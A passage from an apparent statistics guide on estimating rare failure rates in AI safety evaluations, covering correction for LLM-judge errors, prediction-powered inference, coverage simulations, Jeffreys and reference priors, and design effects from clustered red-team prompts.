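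More labels help, but the evaluator needs about 6,000 labelled acceptable responses to bring the standard error down to a quarter of a percentage point, even with unlimited judge-scored prompts. Having people label a random sample of responses, without using the judge, would take about 1,600 labels for the same precision. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition for the corrected judge to beat human labels alone. If the judge has the same error rate on failures and acceptable responses, and 1% of responses are failures, it must be right more than 99% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Both tasks involve win rates well away from zero, where the condition is much easier to meet than it is for rare failures.

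The evaluator can also choose which kind of response to label. Under the variance formula, the best split in the example is about 56 acceptable responses for every failure. Lee and colleagues propose a simpler rule for accurate judges that uses the flagged rate in place of the true failure rate. It gives a ratio of about 14 to 1, because most of the flags are false. Even so, splitting 200 labels at that ratio cuts the standard error from 2.2 to 1.7 points.

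### When the corrected rate is negative

The corrected failure rate is negative whenever the judge flags a smaller share of the test responses than of the responses labelled acceptable. In the example, with 100 labels of each kind, this happens in 29% of tests. The usual remedy is to replace the negative estimate with zero, but handling an interval takes more care.

Lee and colleagues use an interval from veterinary statistics that adds artificial successes and failures to each count, shifts the centre slightly, and cuts off whatever lies outside 0 to 100%. With typical counts in the example, the interval runs from 0% to 4.9%. If the judge wrongly flagged 10 of the 100 acceptable calibration responses but flagged only 15 of the 500 test responses, both ends would be negative, and the cut would leave an interval from 0% to 0%. The evaluator would then report certainty that the model never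 fails, even though nobody had read the 15 flagged test responses.

Such counts would be very unlikely if the judge had the same false positive rate in the calibration and test sets. They become likely when people fill the calibration set with borderline cases to study the judge's mistakes. An interval that collapses to zero is then a sign that the calibration set does not represent the test set.

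### A joint posterior

A Bayesian analysis handles the boundary without a cut. Let $k$ be the number of flags in the test, $x_1$ the number among the labelled failures and $x_0$ the number among the labelled acceptable responses. With independent Jeffreys priors on $\theta$, $s$ and $f$, the joint posterior is proportional to

$$p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\;s^{x_1-\frac12}(1-s)^{m_1-x_1-\frac12}\;f^{x_0-\frac12}(1-f)^{m_0-x_0-\frac12}\;\theta^{-\frac12}(1-\theta)^{-\frac12},$$

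where $p$ stands for $s\theta+f(1-\theta)$. Integrating out $s$ and $f$ gives the posterior for $\theta$, which never puts weight below zero.

Jeffreys' rule for the whole model gives a different prior. The data are three independent binomial counts with rates $p$, $s$ and $f$, so the rule gives a product of Beta(1/2, 1/2) densities in those three rates. In terms of $\theta$ this becomes

$$\pi(\theta,s,f)\propto\frac{|s-f|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,s(1-s)\,f(1-f)}} .$$

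If the judge does better than chance, we can easily simulate this posterior by drawing $p$, $s$ and $f$ from their separate Beta posteriors, discarding any draw where $p$ is not between $f$ and $s$, and applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the rest.

If a judge flags 19 of 500 responses, 3 of 100 known acceptable responses and 90 of 100 known failures, the 95% upper bound on $\theta$ is about 3.5% with independent priors and about 4.0% with Jeffreys' rule for the whole model. The independent priors give more weight to rates near zero. If the specificity were known to be exactly 97% and the sensitivity 90%, the bound would be 2.8%. The theorem that covered independent category rates doesn't justify either prior, so an evaluator should call them default priors and check their coverage by simulation.

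### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from a random sample of the test responses that people have labelled. It estimates how far the judge is off on average in that sample and subtracts the error from the flagged rate. A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge according to how useful it is. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

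$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}}-\hat p_{\text{lab}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the human failure rate in the labelled sample and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's flagged rates in the test and the labelled sample. With $\lambda=1$ this is the plain method, and with $\lambda=0$ it ignores the judge. The best weight is about $\theta(1-\theta)J/[p(1-p)]$ when the test is much larger than the labelled sample. It falls to zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate falls back on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by an ever smaller $J$.

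In the example the best weight is 0.23. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For yes-or-no labels $\rho^2$ equals $\theta(1-\theta)J^2/[p(1-p)]$, which is 0.20 here. A hundred human labels among 500 responses are then worth 119. The same judge would make them worth 255 if half the responses were failures. Arawjo advises against using a judge when $\rho^2$ is below about 0.2, so a judge with 97% specificity is on the edge of being useless for failures at a rate of 1%, although it agrees with people on 97% of responses.

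A small labelled sample can contain none of the judge's errors. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels per condition and recommends at least 30, but 30 random labels would show no disagreement with the example's judge 39% of the time. Plain prediction-powered inference then treats the judge as perfect and reports the uncorrected interval around 3.9%, so its coverage of the true 1% cannot be much above 61%. The suggested repair is to add two artificial labelled items, one false positive and one false negative. This keeps the estimated bias at zero but widens the interval enough to include 1%.

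The labelled responses must also be a random sample of the responses under test. If 1% of responses are failures, a random sample of 30 contains none 74% of the time, so an evaluator will be tempted to add known failures. If half of the labelled responses were failures, the plain method would estimate a failure rate of 7.4% instead of 1%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid under this shift, provided that the judge's error rates on failures and on acceptable responses are the same in the labelled sample as in the responses under test.

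An easier way to deal with false alarms is to have people read every flagged response. In the example, they would read about 19 responses, of which four or five would be real failures. Missed failures are then the only judge errors left to account for. Five confirmed failures in 500 responses give a 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 2.1% on the rate of failures that the judge catches, or 2.3% on the rate of all failures if the judge's sensitivity is 90%. The evaluator still needs labelled failures to justify the 90% figure.

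### Measured coverage

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test responses and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. They varied the true accuracy from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points and ran 10,000 simulations at each value. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. Intervals corrected for those errors had coverage close to 95% at every value, and the result held for three other judges and for larger calibration sets. In real data from Chatbot Arena, where the researchers took human votes as the truth, coverage for six models was between 95% and 99%, with intervals 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

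The lowest nonzero failure rate in that simulation was 5%. For the running example, with a true rate of 1%, 500 prompts and 100 labels of each kind, a direct calculation shows that the same interval contains the true rate about 97% of the time, so it keeps its coverage at this lower rate. But its upper end is usually several times the true rate, which is little help to a developer who wants to certify a rate below 2%.

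Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. The evaluator measured the judge's errors on one model and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to both. If $J$ differed between the models by only 0.05, coverage was below 95% at moderate values of $J$, and it fell further as the judge got worse. When $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison had lower coverage than the raw one. PPI++, which used labels from each model, had coverage near 95% across the simulations.

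Every method did worse on real data. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where $J$ for one judge was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The correction with shared labels gave an estimate 33 points lower than Qwen's, with an interval from 49 to 19 points lower. With separate labels, the interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. PPI++ correctly showed Gemma as more accurate, but most of its intervals for the difference lay entirely above the true value.

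Arawjo tested significance tests as well as intervals, measuring how often the tests found a difference that did not exist. Across simulated judges with many kinds of bias, nine standard tests did so about 15% of the time on raw judge scores, against a nominal 5%, and 4% to 5% of the time with a prediction-powered correction. On real judge scores, where the groups contained the same items but each was rated by a different judge, the raw tests were wrong 57% to 97% of the time and the corrected ones 4% to 6%. Even when yes-or-no labels agreed with people's at a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect, the error rate was about 37% under strong bias. A corresponding 95% interval for the difference would have about 63% coverage.

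The corrected intervals for single rates had coverage near or above 95% in the same experiments. But the representative yes-or-no population in Arawjo's simulations has a rate of 50%, so 30 labels contain about 15 failures. The results therefore support the method for attacks that often succeed, but provide little evidence about failure rates near 1%.

### When accuracy differs by category

A suite with 50 kinds of attack will rarely have a judge that is equally good at all of them. Fiedler derives the bias from using one model's error rates to correct another's, and the same formula applies to categories. If category $i$ has sensitivity $s_i$ and false positive rate $f_i$, but the evaluator uses the pooled values $s$ and $f$, the error in the corrected rate tends to

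$$\frac{\theta_i\,(s_i-s)+(1-\theta_i)(f_i-f)}{s-f}.$$

For rare failures, the second term dominates. Suppose the pooled false positive rate is 3%, but the judge wrongly flags 8% of acceptable responses to coding prompts. If the true failure rate on coding prompts is 1%, the estimate will be 6.7%. In a category with a false positive rate of 0.5% and a true failure rate of 2%, the estimate will be $-0.8\%$, which the evaluator would report as zero.

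Low sensitivity is more dangerous for attacks that often succeed. For example, if requests in a rare language succeed 20% of the time, and the judge reads that language badly and catches 30% of the failures instead of 90%, the corrected estimate is 6.2%. More prompts narrow the interval around this value, so the interval's coverage tends to zero. This pattern is worth checking for specifically, because an attack that confuses the model under test may well confuse a judge built on a similar model.

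Differences of this size occur in practice. In Fiedler's data, the share of wrong answers that the judge caught ranged from 28% to 92% across four subjects, two judges and two models. Mistral Large caught 28% of Gemma's wrong answers in law and 64% in engineering. In Arawjo's example, six judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average agreed substantially with human scores. The judges overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another, which produced a significant difference between topics ($p=0.0002$) that the human scores did not show ($p=0.47$). The corrected test found a difference in 5% of 300 repetitions, each with a different random sample of 30 human labels per topic.

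The right correction depends on the target. For the suite-wide rate, labelling a random sample of responses from the whole suite is enough for prediction-powered inference, because the method requires only the judge's average error. The Rogan–Gladen correction also works if the labelled failures and labelled acceptable responses each have the same mix of categories as their counterparts in the test. For separate category rates, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's errors within each group and correcting each group separately. That raises the number of unknowns in the 50-category suite from 54 to 152. Measuring a false positive rate of 3% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 290 labelled acceptable responses per category, or nearly 15,000 for 50 categories.

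A hierarchical model for the judge's errors could reduce that number, but with few labels per category it would depend heavily on its prior for the spread, as the model for the failure rates did. With five prompts in each category, the whole suite has only 250 responses, so it is simpler to have people label them all.

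## Coverage measured in simulated evaluations

For a single failure rate with correct labels, an evaluator can calculate coverage as a short sum. A suite with 50 categories, a hierarchical model and an imperfect judge has too many possible results for that, so the evaluator has to simulate tests with known true rates and count how often the intervals contain them.

### How to run the simulation

1. Choose the target, which is either the suite-wide rate $\Theta$ or the mean rate $\mu$ over all the kinds of attack that the suite could have included.
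2. Fix a grid of true rates. For a safety suite it should include 0.1%, 1% and 5%.
3. Fix the number of categories, the number of prompts in each, and the correlation $\rho$ between prompts in the same category. Nobody knows $\rho$ in advance, so repeat the exercise for several values.
4. Simulate many datasets at each setting, and compute all the competing intervals on the same datasets.
5. Count separately the intervals that lie entirely below the true rate and those that lie entirely above it.

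The last step matters because only the intervals below the true rate make a system look safer than it is.

The estimated coverage has a sampling error of its own. With $R$ simulated datasets and true coverage $C$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{R}},$$

which is 0.5 percentage points for 2,000 datasets at 95% coverage and 1.5 points for 200.

A simple example shows why the simulation design should include the correlation. Suppose an evaluator pools the 250 prompts of the 50-category suite and reports the one-sided 95% upper bound from the Jeffreys prior. The target is $\mu$, and each dataset has new categories whose rates follow a Beta distribution. The bound's coverage can then be calculated exactly.

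| True mean rate $\mu$ | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho$ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91.9% | 87.6% | 68.2% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 93.5% | 89.8% | 78.9% | 72.1% |

At a true rate of 1%, the bound is too low only when the test has no failures. That happens in 8% of tests if all categories of attack have the same rate, and in 61% if each category either always works or never does. A simulation that used only a true rate of 0.1%, or only independent prompts, would miss the problem.

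The choice of target changes the result just as much. To measure coverage of $\Theta$, the evaluator uses the same 50 category rates for every dataset. If one attack works half the time and the other 49 never work, $\Theta$ is 1%. The chance of a test with no failures is then only 3.1%, so the same upper bound has 96.9% coverage.

A simulation also measures coverage only under the model that generated the data. Comparing the intervals with real labels can reveal a wrong assumption. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), intervals for a judge's false acceptance rate contained the measured value in 90.5% of settings on one benchmark but only 57.1% on a harder one, partly because the statistical model assumed that every judge does better than chance.

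### True rates drawn from the analyst's own prior

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran the best-known simulations for language model evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They object to error bars based on the central limit theorem, which for a pass rate are Wald intervals. In each experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies and simulated 200 datasets for each accuracy at each sample size (3, 10, 30 and 100), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

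With 100 independent questions, the 95% Wald intervals covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data, also had lower coverage than stated. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had close to the stated coverage.

Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution and used the same distribution as the prior for the Bayesian interval. A Bayesian interval has exact average coverage over its own prior, so 95% coverage was guaranteed, apart from simulation noise or a programming error. The experiment is still good evidence against the Wald and bootstrap intervals, which have no such guarantee.

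Average coverage in these simulations provides very little information about rare failures. On average, only one of 100 uniformly drawn accuracies is above 99%, and there is a 37% chance that none is. The exact coverage of the two-sided uniform-prior interval at the simulated sample sizes shows how much coverage at a particular failure rate can differ from the average.

| True failure rate | 3 items | 10 items | 30 items | 100 items |
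|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 96.4% | 92.1% |
| 5% | 85.7% | 91.4% | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Average over all rates | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

In nearly all of these misses, the whole interval lies above the true failure rate. The exception is 100 items at a true rate of 5%, where a test with no failures gives an interval that ends at 3.6%. At the same 5% rate, a Jeffreys prior would raise coverage from 85.7% to 99.3% with three items, but lower it from 96.6% to 93.5% with 100.

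The second experiment used clustered questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. The data came from the beta-binomial model, with a uniform distribution for the overall accuracy and a Gamma(1,1) distribution for the concentration $d$. Among the methods tested, only the Bayesian interval based on this clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size. The Wald interval's coverage was still too low in small samples with clustered standard errors, the usual correction. Here too, the Bayesian inference used the distributions that had generated the data, so the theorem guaranteed its average coverage. The experiment does show that ignoring clusters substantially reduces coverage.

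Bowyer and colleagues tested mismatched priors in an appendix. They kept the uniform prior for inference but drew the true accuracies from Beta(10,10), Beta(100,20) or Beta(20,100). For independent questions, the mismatch mostly made the Bayesian intervals too wide, and the effect faded quickly as the samples grew. These distributions are concentrated around accuracies of 50%, 83% and 17%, and even the one with the highest accuracies, Beta(100,20), almost never produces a failure rate below 8%.

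In the appendix, Bowyer and colleagues also fix the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulate 3,000 datasets at each value, which allows coverage to be measured at a given rate. They describe the results as much the same as before and present them as plots. The lowest failure rate is 5%, so none of the tests covers the lower rates that matter for a well-defended model.

In the clustered version of these tests, the mismatch affects only the overall accuracy. The upper bound for a clean suite depends most on $d$, which is still drawn from Gamma(1,1) in every dataset, as the inference assumes. Gamma(1,1) gives a 63% probability to values below 1, so it assumes that categories differ greatly. After 250 clean prompts in 50 categories, the model's 95% upper bound on $\mu$ would be just under 4%, compared with 1.2% from pooling. This bound is very cautious if the categories are alike, but if each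 kind of attack either always works or never does, coverage is still only about 85% when the true $\mu$ is just above it.

The recommended computation draws 10,000 values of the accuracy and $d$ from the prior and weights each pair by how well it explains the data. When failures are rare, most draws get almost no weight. For the clean suite, the 10,000 draws are about as informative as 200 draws from the posterior, so the end of the interval would change noticeably from run to run. An evaluator can fix this with more draws or a better sampling method.

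Bowyer and colleagues also compared two models using the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of success by the other's. The standard method with guaranteed coverage, based on Fisher's exact test, gave infinitely wide intervals in 43.5% of datasets with three questions per model and in 1.9% of those with 100. The Bayesian intervals were finite and had good average coverage. But the odds ratio, like the ratio of two failure rates, has no maximum, so intervals that are always finite must have zero coverage for extreme enough values.

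### The reference prior against its rivals

Arawjo tested the Jeffreys prior directly, which for one rate is also the reference prior. The simulations fixed twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98% and ran 2,000 datasets at each combination of pass rate and sample size, for samples of up to 100 items. Because the rates were fixed, the results include the lowest coverage in any single setting as well as the average. Arawjo also reports the interval score, which combines width and accuracy. For a 95% interval from $L$ to $U$ it is

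$$(U-L)+40\,\max(L-\theta,\ \theta-U,\ 0),$$

so a miss costs 40 times the distance between the interval and the true rate. Lower scores are better.

| Interval | Mean coverage | Lowest coverage | Mean width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 0.202 | 0.239 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 | 0.244 |
| Uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 0.209 | 0.245 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 | 0.248 |
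| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 | 0.441 |

The Jeffreys prior had the best score, but Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval and makes it the default in the accompanying software. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, and Arawjo prefers a frequentist method for consistency. This preference is not evidence against the reference prior, and the software uses a Bayesian interval by default for paired ratings on a five-point scale.

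A developer choosing between the two priors from the table alone would pick the Jeffreys prior because its lowest coverage is higher, but its errors are more dangerous because more of them understate the failure rate. With ten items and a true failure rate of 2%, one failure is enough to push the lower end of the uniform-prior interval to 2.3%. The chance of at least one failure is 18.3%, so exact coverage is 81.7%, close to the lowest figure in the table. All of those misses overstate the failure rate. The Jeffreys prior's low point is at 50 items and a true rate of 5%, where its exact coverage is 88.5%. Two-thirds of the misses there occur when the test finds no failures and the whole interval falls below the true rate.

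The interval score has the same limitation, since it penalizes misses on either side equally. A safety evaluator could use a version with a heavier penalty when the true rate is above the interval. The Jeffreys prior has only a small lead and might well lose it under such a score.

Arawjo repeated the comparison on real evaluation results by drawing small random samples from large benchmarks and treating each full benchmark's score as the true rate. Average coverage was 95.6% for the Jeffreys prior, 95.8% for Wilson and 95.9% for the uniform prior. Here the uniform prior and Wilson had slightly better interval scores than the Jeffreys prior, so the ranking of the three depends on the mix of true rates.

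Arawjo's simulations also test one of Bowyer and colleagues' methods, a Bayesian interval for comparing two models on the same questions. Arawjo prefers an older interval by Bonett and Price, which adds a small correction to the Wald interval for a paired difference. The Bonett-Price interval had mean coverage of 97.9% and a minimum of 91.7%, compared with 97.4% and 89.0% for the Bayesian interval. When the models were equally good, the Bonett-Price interval wrongly indicated a difference 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the Bayesian interval.

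The evidence for that preference is weaker than it appears. These comparisons used 300 datasets per setting, which gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points at 95% coverage. Across a few hundred settings, the lowest measured coverage would typically be about 91% even for a method with exactly 95% coverage in every setting. Both false positive rates are well below the permitted 5%, and the Bayesian method detected real differences slightly more often, 24.4% of the time compared with 20.4% for the other method. A clearer reason to avoid the Bayesian method is that it deteriorates beyond about 125 items. Arawjo doesn't give a cause, but the method relies on weighted draws from the prior, and a larger sample leaves fewer draws with substantial weight.

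None of these results cover a category with five prompts. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for samples below 15, and the simulations stop at a failure rate of 2%. They also do not test an interval for a single rate when the items are clustered.

### Many texts from each person

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) studies clusters in psychology, where researchers use language models to classify texts and one person often writes many of them. If the model classifies some people's writing more accurately than others', its errors on texts by the same person will be correlated. A suite with several prompts per kind of attack has the same statistical problem.

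Anglin first tested independent texts, with true success rates from 50% to 95% and samples of 10 to 250. When the true rate was 95%, the Wald interval had 40% coverage with 10 texts and 66% with 20. At that rate, the classifier has a 60% chance of making no errors on 10 texts, in which case the interval has zero width. The Agresti–Coull interval adds two successes and two failures before applying the Wald formula, and its coverage never fell below 92.5%. Its centre is the posterior mean under a Beta(2,2) prior, although the interval is not Bayesian.

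Of the three, only Anglin records which side the misses fell on. When the ordinary bootstrap missed, it usually overstated the classifier's performance. Adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling roughly balanced the misses, except in small samples at a success rate of 95%, where the remaining misses mostly understated performance. Adding two of each overcorrected, and coverage dropped to 25% in some small samples with high success rates.

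For nested texts, Anglin simulated a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. Each person's success rate came from a Beta distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In the hierarchical model's notation, the failure rate $\mu$ is 10% and the concentration $d$ is 8, so the correlation $\rho$ between two texts by the same person is about 0.11. Each simulated study sampled 5 to 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts from each, and Anglin ran 1,000 studies at each size.

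With 30 texts per person, the Agresti–Coull interval covered the true rate only about 65% of the time if it treated the texts as independent. A standard formula from survey statistics explains the size of the drop. With $B$ texts per person, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by the design effect,

$$1+\rho\,(B-1).$$

With 30 texts per person, the design effect is about 4.2, so an interval that ignores it is less than half as wide as it should be, and the normal approximation predicts 66% coverage. With 3 texts per person, the design effect is 1.2 and the predicted coverage is 92%. The same correlation in a suite with 5 prompts per category would give about 90% coverage.

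The remedy is to divide the sample size by the design effect and then correct for the small number of people. For 20 people with 30 texts each, the 600 texts count as about 142 after the first step. The second step uses a $t$ distribution with 19 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution, which reduces the effective sample size further, to about 125. In the simulations with 20 people, the first step alone gave 93.0% coverage, and both together gave 94.7%. A bootstrap that resampled people and then texts within each person also reached 94.7%, provided it included the artificial success and failure.

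Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist method for clustered data, and these results provide one for failure rates around 10%. It does not work well when failures are rare, because it requires an estimate of $\rho$ and a test with no failures has no variation from which to estimate it. With a single failure in the 50-category suite, the usual estimate of $\rho$ is exactly zero whatever the true correlation, so the adjusted interval hardly differs from one that ignores clusters. A Bayesian model can still produce an answer in these cases, but it depends on the prior for $d$.

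The design effect also affects how to divide a fixed number of samples. For 400 texts, a success rate of 90% and a correlation of 0.1, Anglin calculates that the interval extends 4.3 percentage points either side of its centre with 10 texts per person and 9.3 points with 50. An evaluator who wants to estimate $\mu$ should therefore add new kinds of attack before adding prompts to existing kinds. Clustering matters because the study samples people first and then takes several texts from each. When Anglin instead drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole population, so that few came from the same person, ordinary intervals had about 95% coverage at every correlation tested.

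Anglin notes that the nested simulations use only one correlation and one level of performance. They include no Bayesian interval and no failure rate below 10%, and the independent simulations go no lower than 5%.

### Rare failures and red-team data

Only Arawjo's study tests a reference prior, and only for a single rate with independent items. Bowyer and colleagues put uniform priors on the success rates and use no reference prior for any other parameter. No study here tests a reference prior on the shared parameters of a hierarchical model. Lei and Si's simulations did measure coverage for each group, but they used other priors and had about 95 tests in each area.

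None of these studies includes the 0.1% and 1% points of the grid either. Exact calculation gives the coverage at those points for a single rate with correct labels, but for a clustered suite it does so only in simple cases such as the pooled bound above.

Red-team studies report intervals, usually without testing their coverage. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, ran 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and gave Wilson intervals calculated as if the 5,000 results were independent. Runs of the same prompt are likely to agree more often than runs of different prompts. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt were 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and a 95% interval for the success rate on new prompts would have about 74% coverage. If the outcome never changed between seeds, coverage would be about 62%. But for the average over those same 1,000 prompts, the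 interval would be wider than necessary, because the choice of prompts would add no uncertainty.

The closest thing to a coverage test on safety data is Arawjo's resampling of benchmarks, which include one model's results on SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful questions. Arawjo pools these with results on reasoning, knowledge and language tasks, so the study has no separate coverage figure for safety prompts. The small tests are random draws from a fixed list, so their items are exchangeable whatever the list contains. Red-team attacks are not a random sample when the team finds one that works and then writes ten variations of it.

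## Test items that are not exchangeable

Ten variations of one successful attack give an evaluator less information than ten attacks written by ten different people. If the first variation works, the others probably will too. Counting them as ten independent prompts makes the credible interval too narrow. Changing the prior does not fix this, because the variations are not exchangeable with the rest of the test.

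### What de Finetti's theorem allows

For an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, de Finetti's theorem states that there is exactly one distribution $\pi$ for which any particular sequence of $n$ results with $k$ failures has probability

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\pi(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the long-run share of failures. An evaluator who thinks the order of the prompts does not matter can therefore use a binomial likelihood and a prior on a single rate. The theorem does not help choose the prior, because the outcomes are exchangeable under every $\pi$.

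Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability describes the analyst's information, not the physical process. For example, when someone draws balls from an urn, the urn's composition is fixed but unknown, and was not itself drawn from a prior.

The sequence of outcomes must be able to continue indefinitely. If exactly one of two prompts triggers a failure, and each is equally likely to be the one that does, the outcomes are exchangeable. But no prior on a common failure rate can give each prompt a 50% chance of failing while making two failures impossible. The problem is negligible for a modest sample from a large population.

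De Finetti also considered weaker symmetry. If two coins look identical, all their tosses are exchangeable. If they look almost alike, the tosses of one still tell us something about the other, but less directly. Outcomes are partially exchangeable when we can reorder them within each group but not between groups. With $k_j$ failures in $n_j$ prompts from group $j$, the theorem becomes

$$P(\text{data})=\int\prod_{j=1}^{M}\theta_j^{k_j}(1-\theta_j)^{n_j-k_j}\,d\pi(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M).$$

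Each group has its own rate, and a joint prior determines how much data from one group affects the estimates for the others. A hierarchical model also assumes that the groups themselves are exchangeable. Fortini and Petrone illustrate this with hospitals that test a treatment. If every hospital gives the same dose, a hospital's name doesn't help predict its success rate, so a common distribution for the rates is reasonable. If the doses differ, hospitals with similar doses should have more similar success rates under the prior.

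*Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) points out that ordinary exchangeability is a special case in which the analyst ignores the groups. An evaluator who shuffles the prompts and deletes their labels is ignoring the groups in this way.

### Why the prior fails along with the model

A reference prior is calculated from the sampling model, so errors in the model also affect the prior. Suppose a suite has 20 requests with 10 paraphrases each, and all the paraphrases of a request always give the same result. If the AI fails on one request, the binomial likelihood counts ten failures and contributes a factor of $\theta^{10}$ to the posterior instead of $\theta$.

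If the paraphrases agree only partly, the correct model must also include their correlation $\rho$. The binomial model has no such parameter, so the reference algorithm applied to it cannot give a prior for $\rho$. The imaginary experiment behind the prior also becomes ambiguous, because its endless repetitions could use either new requests or new paraphrases of the same 20 requests. New requests would reveal the failure rate for requests of this kind, while new paraphrases would reveal only the average rate for those 20.

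Coverage is ambiguous in the same way, because the repeated samples could contain new requests or only new paraphrases of the same ones. An interval can have good coverage in one case and poor coverage in the other.

### Paraphrases and the design effect

With $n$ prompts in groups of $m$, dividing $n$ by the design effect introduced earlier gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative:

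$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 20 requests with 10 paraphrases each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1+9\times0.5=5.5$, so the 200 prompts give about as much information as 36 independent ones. More paraphrases would barely help, since the effective sample size for 20 requests with this correlation cannot exceed $20/0.5=40$.

If 10 of the 200 prompts produce failures, we adjust the Jeffreys interval by dividing the numbers of failures and successes by 5.5, which gives 1.8 failures in 36.4 prompts.

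| Analysis | Posterior | 95% interval | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 independent prompts | Beta(10.5, 190.5) | 2.6% to 8.7% | 8.0% |
| 36.4 effective prompts | Beta(2.3, 35.0) | 1.0% to 15.7% | 13.7% |

The narrower interval is suitable for the average failure rate of these 20 requests but too narrow for that of the population they represent. If the requests' failure rates follow a Beta distribution with mean 5% and $\rho=0.5$, 31% of tests have five or fewer failures, which puts the unadjusted upper bound below 5%. The unadjusted bound therefore has 69% coverage. The adjusted bound has at least 94% coverage at every true rate up to 7%.

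That good result depends on the Beta distribution as well as on $\rho$. Suppose instead that about one request in ten fails half the time and the others never fail. The mean and the correlation can be the same as before, but a clean test is much more likely. The adjusted bound after a clean test is 5.1%, and when the true rate is just above that, coverage falls to 87%. Kaur therefore calls putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula a "first-order heuristic" and recommends modeling the dependence, for example with a beta-binomial.

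An evaluator cannot tell from the total number of failures how correlated they are. Ten failures could all come from one request, in which case the suite has one bad request in 20 and the Jeffreys interval is 0.5% to 21%. If they came from ten different requests, there would be no sign of clustering, and the first row of the table would be closer to the truth. The evaluator therefore has to keep the results for each request.

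Correlations of this kind are common in capability benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for groups of related questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, the adjustment made the standard error 1.88 times as large. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 within each group, so the 2,500 items carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP and 1.10 on RACE-H, two reading tests with several questions per passage, so there is no typical value that a safety evaluator could use.

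### Shared templates and repeated runs

A jailbreak template is a fixed text, such as a role-play scenario, into which the tester inserts different harmful requests. Even a small correlation matters when many prompts share a template. Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4 for 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1. The same problem occurs in household surveys, where a correlation of 0.034 is enough to double the variance with 30 people per cluster, according to the formula in *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys*.

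Suites often combine every request with every template, so that each prompt belongs to two groups. Write $R$ for the number of requests and $T$ for the number of templates, with correlation $\rho_r$ between prompts that share a request and $\rho_t$ between prompts that share a template. Counting the correlated pairs gives a design effect of

$$1+(T-1)\rho_r+(R-1)\rho_t .$$

If the 200 prompts combine 20 requests with 10 templates, and $\rho_r = 0.5$ and $\rho_t = 0.1$, then the design effect is 7.4 and the suite estimates the failure rate about as precisely as 27 independent prompts would. Adding requests can't raise that number above $10/0.1=100$ if the evaluator keeps the same 10 templates. The appropriate assumption is separate exchangeability, which allows us to reorder the requests and the templates but not the individual prompts.

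Several runs of one prompt form a group too. With $n$ prompts and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right],$$

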